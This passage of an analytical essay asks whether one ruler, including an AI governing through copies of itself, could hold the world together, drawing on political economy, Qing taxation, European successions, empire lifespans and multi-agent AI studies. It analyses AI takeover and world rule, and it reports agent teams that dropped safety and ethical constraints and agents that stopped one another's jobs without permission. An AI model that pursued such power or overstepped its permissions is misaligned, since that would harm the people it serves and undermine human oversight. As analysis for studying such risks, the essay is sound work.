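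Present models are nowhere near this fast. They write at most a few thousand words or parts of words a second, roughly a thousand times as fast as a person talks. At that speed, an exchange with the far side of the Earth would be equivalent to a wait of just over three minutes for a person.

| Exchange between Earth and | Actual time | Felt at 1,000 times human speed | Felt at a million times human speed |
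|---|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars at its closest | 6.1 minutes | 4.2 days | 12 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |

The Mars figures assume distances from Earth of 55 million and 400 million kilometres. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a round trip of about 4.3 to 21 minutes, but these look like one-way times. A round trip of 4.3 minutes would put Mars 39 million kilometres away, which is closer than it ever comes.

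Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a machine landing on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Their examples on Earth are trading programs, which gain by running close to the exchange, and combat drones, which may have to respond within milliseconds. At very high speeds, even the time a signal takes to cross a computer chip can matter.

These examples pose little threat to a ruler. A drone that dodges a missile without asking permission is following a standing instruction, much like a governor who grants a marriage licence. The ruler can check what it did a fraction of a second later and change the instruction. If the drone's records go straight to the centre, it can't keep quiet as the governor of Ceylon did, unless it can falsify them. Whether it would try to depends on its loyalty rather than on delay.

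The importance of the felt delay depends on whom the AI is ruling. Human rebels need minutes to agree on a plan and hours to gather, so an AI would have time to respond however fast it thought. A rival AI that also thought a million times faster than a human could do 2.3 days of thinking before a reply arrived from the far side of the Earth. But thinking faster would not let it move lorries or build weapons any faster, so the delay would help it most in a fight entirely in software, such as an attempt to seize a data centre's computers. The ruler would need guards with authority to act at once in every data centre.

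On Earth, then, delay is a weak reason to think that no AI could rule the world. It may force the ruler to delegate decisions that must be made within a fraction of a second, but it no longer gives a distant governor months to start a war or build up an army. Sending force still takes longer than sending an order, so the ruler, like the Romans, needs soldiers or machines nearby in case a subordinate refuses to obey.

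Distance would again limit control in space, although humans could exchange messages with a colony on Mars faster than London could exchange telegrams with Ceylon. Soldiers or machines would take months to arrive, so a rebellious colony would have time to prepare even though Earth would hear of the revolt within half an hour. If the colony and its ruler were both AIs running a million times faster than humans, each exchange of messages would feel like at least a decade. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a ruler on Earth would wait about eight and a half years for an answer from there, over four times as long as the slowest exchange of letters with India.

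## Disloyal subordinates and disputed successions

Faster messages help a ruler find out what subordinates are doing, but they don't make subordinates want what the ruler wants. This is the principal-agent problem again, with the ruler as the principal and the ministers, generals and governors he can't fully watch as his agents.

Employers have this problem too, but it is more dangerous for rulers because a disloyal general can take over the country. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with two colleagues on a model of dictators and their right-hand men in which the agent can try to become the principal by staging a coup. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, cite Milan Svolik's research on how authoritarian rulers left office between 1946 and 2008. Most departures were unconstitutional, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those.

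Once a state grows too large for a ruler's own household to run, he has to share power with generals, ministers or landowners, who can then use it against him.

### Able ministers and loyal ones

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, argues that a competent minister is also best able to judge when betrayal will succeed, so a dictator may prefer someone less able. Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of how dictators choose between loyalty and competence.

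Suppose an enemy asks a minister to help overthrow the ruler. Half of such enemies are strong enough to win with his help. If he joins one of the others, they will lose and the ruler will execute him. His job is worth 10 units to him, a successful betrayal 30, and a failed one −100. A minister who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones can expect to lose 35 by joining, so he stays loyal. A minister who can always tell will betray the ruler half the time. Harsher punishment won't deter him, because he never joins the losing side. The ruler has to make the job worth more than 30 to him, or hire a minister who can't tell which enemies are strong.

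A ruler who hires incompetent subordinates learns less. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal incompetents, although they need good information to survive. Their later model, revised in 2026 as *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, adds repression. Repression makes the ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he cares even more about loyalty. His decisions get worse, and nobody around him can prevent a disastrous one.

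The 2011 model helps explain a tendency, but it does not predict how much ability a ruler will give up. One of its creators called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). China is a difficult case for the model. From the Song dynasty (960–1279) onwards, emperors chose officials mainly by competitive examination, yet usurpation became extremely rare, perhaps because the officials had no hereditary power. If so, a ruler can safely employ brilliant engineers and accountants, and needs to worry about ability mainly in people who could decide whether he survives, such as the commander of his guard.

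### Why a ruler might need a court that can depose him

A ruler who offers high pay for loyalty also has to persuade his supporters that he will keep paying. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks why they would believe him, since the ruler can keep the money he promised them once he has defeated his rivals.

In Myerson's model, whoever rules an island receives its revenue. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler fights each one with the help of captains, who bring troops. If the ruler has *n* captains and the challenger has *m*, the ruler's chance of winning is:

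p = n^s/(n^s + m^s)

The number *s* measures how much the larger force's advantage counts. A captain bears a cost *c* in each battle, challengers arrive at an average rate λ, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. The lowest income for which a captain will fight is:

c(δ + λ)/p

In Myerson's example, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, the discount rate is 5%, the cost of a battle is 5 and *s* is 1.5. If each side has 30 captains, the ruler wins half his battles and must pay each captain 2.5 a year, which takes 75, or 83%, of his revenue. The remaining 15 a year, for as long as he keeps winning, is worth 100 to him today. But if he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 360. He would therefore break his promise to pay, and the captains can foresee this, so they won't fight for him.

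If the ruler deals with each captain separately, a captain he cheats can only leave, and the others don't find out. A court where the captains meet regularly solves part of the problem, because even an unexplained absence may make them suspect that something is wrong. But if all they can do is refuse to fight the next challenger, the ruler still prefers the 360 he gets by cheating. The court has to be able to bring him down at once. The captains can then trust him, because cheating is worth nothing to him and paying them is worth 100.

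This makes a ruler whose supporters can depose him stronger than one who answers to nobody. In the example, a ruler without a court can't recruit a single captain once his rivals have more than about 12. A court that can only withhold support raises this limit to about 16, and a court that can depose him raises it to 38. Rivals whose courts can depose them will have 30 captains each, so only a ruler with the same kind of court can compete.

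Having few challengers makes the ruler's promises harder to believe. Under Myerson's formulas, if a challenger came only once a century, each would bring roughly 115 captains, because the winner could expect a long reign. A ruler without a strong court could recruit no captains against a rival who had more than 14. A world ruler who had reduced the danger of rebellion without ending it would be in this position. If no challenger could ever appear, he wouldn't need captains, since in the model they are useful only in battle.

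Kokkonen and Sundell's data on European monarchs provide a rough test, because a parliament is somewhat like a court. Across countries, monarchs with parliaments had about half the risk of being overthrown, but the difference disappeared when Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same country. They counted a parliament if it met even once in a century, so neither result is much evidence about the small circle of supporters in Myerson's model.

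Myerson's argument suggests that a human conqueror of the world would have to answer to the people who had helped him. This also doesn't rule out a singleton, since Bostrom's definition allows the highest agency to be a group.

### Why Chinese emperors taxed lightly

Captains and ministers at least work near the ruler, but a larger territory has more officials who work far away. In *Size and dynastic decline*, Sng (2014) argues that having so many distant officials forced the emperors of China's Qing dynasty (1644–1911) to keep taxes low.

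In Sng's model, a ruler sends out officials to collect taxes, who demand extra for themselves. They can't cheat the powerful local families, who would complain to the capital, so they take it from the peasants. The more an official takes, the more likely the ruler is to notice, but this chance rises more slowly where the ruler can't watch closely. If the peasants lose too much in total, they revolt.

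Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than 30% of their harvest. Near the capital, officials dare to take only 5%, so the ruler can tax 25%. In a distant province, officials take 20%, so he can tax only 10%.

Higher salaries may cost more than they save. In the 2011 draft of the paper, Sng imagines an official who could extort $1,000 with a 20% chance of getting caught. If the only penalty were losing his salary, it would have to exceed $4,000 to keep him honest. Harsher punishments have a drawback too, because the ruler sometimes punishes innocent officials, and honest officials will resign if they fear this.

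Sng's best evidence comes from the geography of taxation in 1820. Prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per person, after allowing for population density. They also had fewer counties for their area, and counties collected the tax. Sng found no similar pattern around Kaifeng or Nanjing, which had been capitals before Beijing. This suggests that the emperors had not simply inherited the layout of counties from earlier dynasties.

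Each of about 1,500 counties had a magistrate, whose office could steal by adding a tiny amount to every household's tax bill without anyone noticing. One estimate that Sng cites puts a magistrate's illegal income in the early nineteenth century at 30,000 taels of silver a year, against official pay of at most about 2,300. Across all magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in silver taxes that reached the state each year in the 1840s. Sng accepts that people may question these estimates.

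The model also predicts that economic growth can make the ruler poorer, because officials have more to steal. Sng calculates that the state's revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685, but only 2.3% by 1848. This decline is weaker evidence for the model than the geography is, because the land tax was set in silver and hardly changed, so it lost value as prices rose in the eighteenth century. Sng's evidence that corruption was getting worse is also only anecdotal. Sng and Moriguchi compared China with Japan, a much smaller country, and found that China taxed less per person, and that Japan's revenue kept pace with its population while China's fell after 1750. That fits the argument, but the two countries differed in many ways besides size.

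Ma and Rubin explain the low taxes differently. An absolute ruler can't convincingly promise not to seize his own officials' wealth, much as Myerson's ruler can't convincingly promise to pay his captains. He may therefore do best to pay his officials little, ask them for little tax and let them keep whatever else they collect. On this view, China's emperors chose not to build an administration that could watch officials closely, because officials felt safer when the emperor knew less about them. Both this explanation and Sng's could be true, but Ma and Rubin's doesn't obviously explain why taxes fell with distance from Beijing.

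If Sng is right, a large territory yields less revenue per person, but a distant province can still bring in more than it costs. The Qing ruled for 267 years. The danger was that revenue would no longer pay for enough soldiers. Guangdong province had about 73,000 troops in 1689 and 68,000 in 1849, although its population tripled between 1766 and 1820 alone. The Taiping Rebellion, which started in neighbouring Guangxi in 1850, nearly overthrew the dynasty.

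### The problem of the heir

Even loyal subordinates have to think about what will happen when the ruler dies. They support him because he rewards them, and the next ruler may not. If nobody knows who will succeed him, each has a reason to prepare for a fight, or to stage a coup before someone else does. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem. Montesquieu thought uncertainty about the succession made contenders for the throne more ambitious, since those who lost could expect prison or death.

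Naming an heir solves the coordination problem but creates what the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem. The heir takes power when the ruler dies, and his new status attracts followers who could help him kill the ruler.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduces both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait. If a king of 50 lives another 15 years, a son of 25 will inherit at 40, whereas a brother of 48 would inherit at 63, if he lived that long.

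When the eldest son inherits the throne, the new king may be a fool or a child. Rousseau thought people had accepted this risk to avoid quarrels over the choice of a good king.

### Nearly a thousand European monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which the elite usually chose someone from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before his sons. They counted a monarch as overthrown if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

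| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share overthrown | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

These differences might have other causes, such as a general decline in violence. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a Cox model, which compares each monarch who fell with others who had already reigned as long. A monarch who died naturally drops out of the comparison at death. After allowing for trends over time, they found the risk of overthrow was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. When they accounted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the difference fell to 63%.

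Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. To address part of this objection, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within countries that changed their rules, and the risk was still 66% lower under primogeniture. This comparison removes lasting differences between countries, but a country might have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger. They also counted a new law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. This leaves out attempts that failed immediately, though they applied the same test to all three systems.

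Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were at least four times as likely to fall as those whose sons did. This seems to support Tullock's point about age, but rebels who overthrow a king are unlikely to crown his son, so the overthrows themselves may explain some of the difference. The comparison within countries is better evidence. The risk under agnatic seniority was about 2.6 times the risk under election, so having an heir of nearly the ruler's own age seems more dangerous than having no heir.

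OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how a monarch's death in this period often brought civil war or invasion. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports a later study of 27 monarchies, in which primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions. Quarrels among heirs also helped to split the Carolingian and Mongol empires.

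Disputes over the throne therefore give no reason to think that world rule is impossible. Primogeniture, a simple rule, made them much rarer, though it didn't end them. Its main drawback seems to have been that for the first two or three centuries it left states more exposed to foreign enemies, perhaps because it produced inexperienced kings. That might matter less to a world ruler, who would have no foreign enemies.

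### An undying ruler whose servants share its aims

All these problems arise because people have separate interests, die, and cannot rule alone. A ruler that never died of old age, or whose servants wanted exactly what it wanted, might avoid some of them.

| Problem | If the ruler never aged | If its servants shared its aims |
|---|---|---|
| Able ministers betray the ruler | Remains | Disappears |
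| Supporters doubt the ruler's promises | Remains | Disappears |
| Distant officials extort money | Remains | Disappears |
| The heir wants the throne early | Remains, and may get worse | Disappears |
| Nobody knows who will rule next | Matters only if someone overthrows the ruler | Hardly matters |

Living forever would not help a ruler much. In Myerson's model, nobody dies of old age, and rulers lose power only in battle. Perfect patience, which means valuing income in a thousand years as much as income today, doesn't solve the problem either. With a discount rate of zero, rivals in the example would have about 39 captains each, and a ruler without a strong court could recruit none against a rival with more than 25. An undying ruler would also take away the crown prince's reason to wait, because an ambitious subordinate could never inherit the throne and would have to seize it.

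If subordinates shared the ruler's aims, the main premise of every model would no longer hold. The ruler could appoint the most capable minister available, because the minister would have nothing to gain from betrayal. Supporters would need no promise of reward, since victory would already give them what they wanted. Officials in distant provinces would send in all the taxes they collected. If an enemy killed the ruler, any of its servants could take over and do the same things, so they would have no reason to fight over the succession. Subordinates could still misunderstand orders or act on outdated information.

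For loyalty, sharing aims has to mean wanting the same outcomes in the world. Two brothers who each want to be emperor have the same ambition, and it makes them enemies. A perfect copy of a selfish ruler might also want the throne for itself. So whether an AI's copies would be loyal to it depends on what the AI wants as well as on how alike they are.

A ruler that needed no helpers would also escape Myerson's problem, and one that didn't tax anybody would escape Sng's. If a ruler does need helpers, and most but not all of them share its aims, the danger from the others depends on which jobs they hold. In Sng's model, if only one official in ten is corrupt, peasants lose on average a tenth as much to extortion as they would if every official were corrupt, so the ruler can tax them almost as much as if all its officials were honest. But a single disloyal commander of the guard could still overthrow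 the ruler.

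## Whether one mind running as many copies escapes the limits

A human ruler can't find a million servants who want exactly what he wants, but an AI might make them by copying itself. Software costs little to copy, and the copies can all run at once on different computers.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that this would let organisations grow far beyond their present size. Large firms already benefit from spreading fixed costs over more customers, and monopolies in different industries can gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other. Suppose a monopoly steelmaker can make a sheet for £10 but charges £15, and a monopoly carmaker has a use for it worth £12. The carmaker won't buy it, but a single owner of both firms would use the steel and gain £2. In Dai's view, firms eventually stop growing because the cost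 of coordinating people rises faster than their number.

Dai thinks most of that cost comes from differences in values. A buyer won't tell a seller the most he would pay, because the seller would then charge it. A manager hides spare capacity, so the firm pays auditors to find it. Copies of one AGI would have no reason to hide anything from each other, so they could just ask. A firm staffed by them would avoid nearly all these costs. Dai concludes that if output were all that mattered, it might be best for copies of one AGI to control everything.

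The copies could all be loyal to one person, such as a chief executive or a dictator, rather than to the AGI itself. That person would not need Myerson's captains, but would still die one day, and someone would have to decide whom the copies served next. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a rival would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe.

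Dai expects some countries to put all their productive resources under one AGI, which would press others to do the same or fall behind. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that an inefficient country doesn't disappear the way a bankrupt firm does, and that voters may resist concentrating so much power. Dai answered that inefficient countries would still lose wealth and influence, and that military competition would add to the pressure. Even if Dai is right, each country would have its own AGI, and one of them would still have to conquer or absorb the rest to govern the world.

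For a government of copies to act as one mind on the scale of the world, four things have to be true:

1. The copies share goals.
2. They stay alike as they work.
3. They can communicate cheaply.
4. The work divides well among them.

Whether anyone can build an AI whose copies share goals is a technical question, and the argument simply assumes that someone has.

### Nine copies writing one program

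Today's AI agents offer a partial test of how much shared goals achieve. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

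The teams leaned further towards saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and 5 points or less with the other two.

Disloyalty can't explain this, because no agent had anything to gain from a bad program. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was only 4 points. (Another Claude model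 judged these behaviours by reading the transcripts, so the figures depend on its accuracy.)

The project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and wrote down the safety requirements for everybody. Together these measures, which any human manager would recognize, brought the teams back to about the single agent's level. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help.

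So copies with the same assignment can produce something that none of them would have produced alone. Williamson expected control loss even among subordinates who shared their superior's aims, and here a single layer of hierarchy was enough to cause it. However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would do, because we can't assume that greater ability will close the gap or widen it. On a second task, recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An AI able to conquer the world would presumably also think to make someone responsible for checking the whole.

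Dividing the work has benefits too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that over 12 tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole. Even if a ruler had no ethics, its copies might in the same way drop a constraint it did care about, such as keeping certain computer chips away from possible rivals.

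### Copies that serve different people

Sharing a model does not by itself make agents loyal to one another. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either a single agent served all the researchers, or each had a separate agent. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

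In teams running on GPT or Qwen models, agents also stopped or cut back one another's jobs without permission, an average of four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. In larger teams, many agents did nothing at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs to do.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In a related task, agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. In a small number of runs, teams with a leader and a shared order of priority achieved 97% of the possible value, compared with 92% or 93% for a coordinator and about 80% for teams without this help.

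These results support Dai's claim that divided aims cause large losses, since much of the loss disappeared once the agents shared a ranking of what mattered. They don't show how much of the loss came from divided aims alone, because the coordinator also saw every request, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's.

### What honest copies still don't know

Shah's main objection to Dai was that agents with identical aims would still have trouble working together, because they know different things and have different skills. When he worked in large companies, the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though he did not feel at odds with its goals.

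Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. If all managers shared the owner's aims, each division could run like a separate firm, and head office could step in only on the rare occasions when it saw a gain from coordinating them. Merging firms would then cost almost nothing, because at worst the divisions would carry on as before. Shah worried that a division with no competitors might become inefficient without anyone being able to tell. Dai suggested giving each division its own accounts and closing any that lost money and didn't help the others.

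Shah came to agree that differences in aims make coordination harder than differences in knowledge do. Dai remained somewhat doubtful because Hanson had also said, without explaining why, that agents with perfectly matching values may still coordinate badly.

Hanson's divisions are a good answer to the claim that a very large organisation must be unworkable. But people on the spot would still make most of the decisions, which is much of what Hayek argued for. The divisions would also need prices for their accounts, so they would have to trade with one another, and the ruler would direct rather little.

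Machines might share knowledge much faster than people do. A person speaks two or three words a second, while the fastest links between computer chips carry terabytes a second. Copies of one neural network might therefore skip language and send each other the numbers the network computes. This should be easiest between exact copies, because the same numbers have the same meaning in both. If copies could pass on what they know without putting it into words, Hayek's argument about tacit knowledge would be weaker.

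Faster communication helps only if the receiving agent takes in the message and acts on it. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tasks, a group of people ordered a meal or booked a trip through their agents, and one of them made a special request. At least 94% of the time, the request went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the runs that had failed with Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 45.5% when those runs were repeated without the block.

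Agents also failed to act on facts they already had. In one task, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where a team of Opus 5 agents failed such a patient, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts. Clearer instructions about when to move a routine appointment raised the teams' success across the whole task from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

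Failing to read messages before acting is probably a passing weakness of present systems, and it would be rash to expect a superintelligence to share it. A limit on attention is harder to remove. If a million copies each sent the centre everything they saw, the centre would need something like a million times one copy's capacity to think about it all. More copies could do the reading, but they would have to send the centre summaries, which would leave things out.

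### Cancer in a body of near-identical cells

A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, nearly all with the same DNA, and they cooperate far more closely than the citizens of any state. Some still become cancerous. A cell may make errors when it copies its DNA, and if an error makes it divide faster, it leaves more descendants with the same error, so the error can spread without a planned rebellion. The body spends resources on repairing DNA, destroying damaged cells and running an immune system, and still sometimes dies of cancer. A ruler made of copies might likewise have to spend resources policing them.

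But computers copy much more accurately than cells do. A ruler could compare each copy's files with the original's and replace any copy that differed. Cancer is also weak evidence for a limit on size. An elephant has far more cells than a mouse but is not more likely to die of cancer, apparently because large animals have evolved better defences.

Comparing files works only if the copies are supposed to remain identical, and a useful subordinate has to learn. After a year of running a copper mine, a copy would know things that a copy commanding an army did not, and learning them might have changed what it wanted. The ruler could stop the copies from changing and have them keep written notes for inspectors to read, or it could replace them every few weeks. Either precaution would lose some of what they had learned. It might be enough for a few years, but even rare changes could add up over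 centuries.

Dai thinks that copies of an AGI could probably specialise without changing their aims. Emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, would find this harder. A ruler who wanted both the best engineer and the best general would have to copy two different people, and they would have different values.

Even frozen copies can behave differently. All the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had identical weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, but an agent assigned one part of the program behaved differently from an agent assigned the whole program. Behaviour depends on instructions and circumstances as well as weights, so an inspector who compared the agents' weights would not have detected the difference.

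Copies that do stay alike can hinder each other. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

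*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure. Nine jobs were waiting. One option could handle six and the other could handle two. When one model's agents all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs instead of eight. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private number and sending those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller option. With nine agents, that rule sends about two there on average, which matches its capacity.

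A ruler could avoid such crowding with a rule like this, or by telling each copy where to go. Shared weaknesses would be harder to avoid. An enemy who found a message that confused one guard could use it on every guard in the world at once. The ruler could protect itself by using different AI systems as guards, but then it would again depend on subordinates that were not its copies.

### Work that splits and work that doesn't

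How much a team gains from extra copies depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had about the same total computing. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns |
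|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Team whose members don't communicate | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Team whose members debate | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Team with a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Team with a coordinator and direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Overall, the teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 81% better, because separate agents could study the news, a company's official filings and its operations at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the stock, both trivial steps, and only the third did necessary work.

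Kim and colleagues also found that the number of turns rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team multiplied its turns by up to 3.3. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little computing left to reason well. This holds only if the computing budget is fixed, and a ruler could add computers along with copies. The teams were also small, with at most nine agents, and used an average of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Kim and colleagues accept that the results might change if agents could share their internal states directly.

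Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, likewise report that teams of LLM agents often gain little on standard tests. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying teams at work, and argued that better models would not remove all of them, because even an organisation of very able individuals can fail if it is badly structured.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a much larger team of about 10,000 agents, all running at once, later solved a problem about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, 27 million times as many as in an average attempt in Kim and colleagues' study.

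The agents spent nearly all their effort on their own work, producing about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent. They sent 2.7 million messages in total, or at most about 270 each. That total is less than 3% of the number needed for every agent to write to every other once.

People did some of the coordinating. Staff at OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems to this one when it looked promising, and used another AI system to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

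This is strong evidence that communication need not overwhelm a team of thousands, but much weaker evidence that the team was efficient, because OpenAI doesn't say how long 1,000 agents would have taken. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

Mathematics also suits a large team unusually well, because thousands of agents can fail harmlessly as long as one succeeds, and a computer can check the proof. A ruler that put 10,000 copies in charge of 10,000 cities would need nearly all of them to succeed. No program could determine for certain whether a city was quiet because the inhabitants were content or because the rebels were well hidden.

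A superintelligence might organise its copies far better than OpenAI's staff did, but it could not divide every task among them. When each step depends on the result of the one before, extra copies have to wait, however intelligent they are.

Copies can divide much of the work of preventing rivals, because a copy guarding a data centre in Brazil seldom needs to know what a copy in Norway is doing. Directing production is harder to divide, since steel that goes to one factory can't go to another. Copies with the same aims would report honestly how much steel each factory needed, but they would still have to work out which factory should get it.

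## How long large empires lasted and why they broke apart

No ruler has governed a large territory through copies of itself, so the direct evidence on how long such territories hold together comes from states run by people. The best-known measurements are in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997). Taagepera, a political scientist, traced the areas of states on historical maps covering 5,000 years, and defined a state's duration as the time its area was above half its stable maximum.

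By this measure, half of the 78 large polities that had ended lasted less than about 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. Taagepera found no trend in duration over the five millennia, and no sign that it depended on size. Empires that grew slowly tended to last longer, but the link was weak. On average, an empire's duration in years was about 25 times the square root of the number of years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum size. An empire that took 16 years to do this would typically last 100 years, and one that took 100 years would typically last 250.

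### Whether states become more fragile with age

If an empire's chance of ending is the same every year, the share of empires that last at least *t* years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifespan. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that this exponential curve fitted 41 empires from before AD 600 in Taagepera's data, with an average lifespan of about 220 years. Their risk of ending was therefore about 0.45% a year, and an empire aged 200 was no more likely to fall in the coming year than one aged 20.

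Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in a different list of 168 empires, with an average lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. A statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential curve, but Ciliberti had first set the curve's average to match the data, which made the test easier to pass.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Luke Kemp, Chi Xu and colleagues used survival analysis to study how a state's risk of ending changes with age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that their data covered 324 premodern states in a dataset called MOROS and 291 polities in Seshat, a historical databank. In both, the risk rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. They therefore disagree with Arbesman only about states in roughly their first two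 centuries.

The protection may be an illusion. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left archaeologists nothing to find, and that historians may file it under uprisings. Researchers also sampled most of Seshat at intervals of a century, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could drop out. Wand assumed a constant risk of ending, λs, and a chance of entering the records that rises with a state's age at a rate set by λp. The number of recorded states with lifespan *t* is then proportional to:

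e^(−λs·t) × (1 − e^(−λp·t))

This fitted the MOROS data practically as well as a rising risk did, and the Seshat data slightly less well. With a constant risk of 0.5% a year, about 10% of states would end within 20 years. If most of those left no trace, young states would look much safer than they were.

| Data | Sample | Typical lifespan | Does the risk rise with age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 78 large polities over 5,000 years | Median of 130 years above half of maximum size | Not tested |
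| Arbesman | 41 empires before AD 600 | Average of about 220 years | No |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Average of 298 years, median of 210 | No |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states in MOROS, 291 polities in Seshat | Most often about 200 years | Yes, for about two centuries |

The lists also define an empire's end differently. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, counts anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of dynasty as an ending, and ends one Roman state when emperors replaced the Republic. Ciliberti's list treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one, while Taagepera counts China from the Manchu conquest to the present as one polity. A change of dynasty that leaves the territory intact is not evidence that the territory was too large to govern, so these figures overstate how often size could have been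 the problem. Finding out why empires broke up requires looking at individual cases.

### Overstretch in Habsburg Spain

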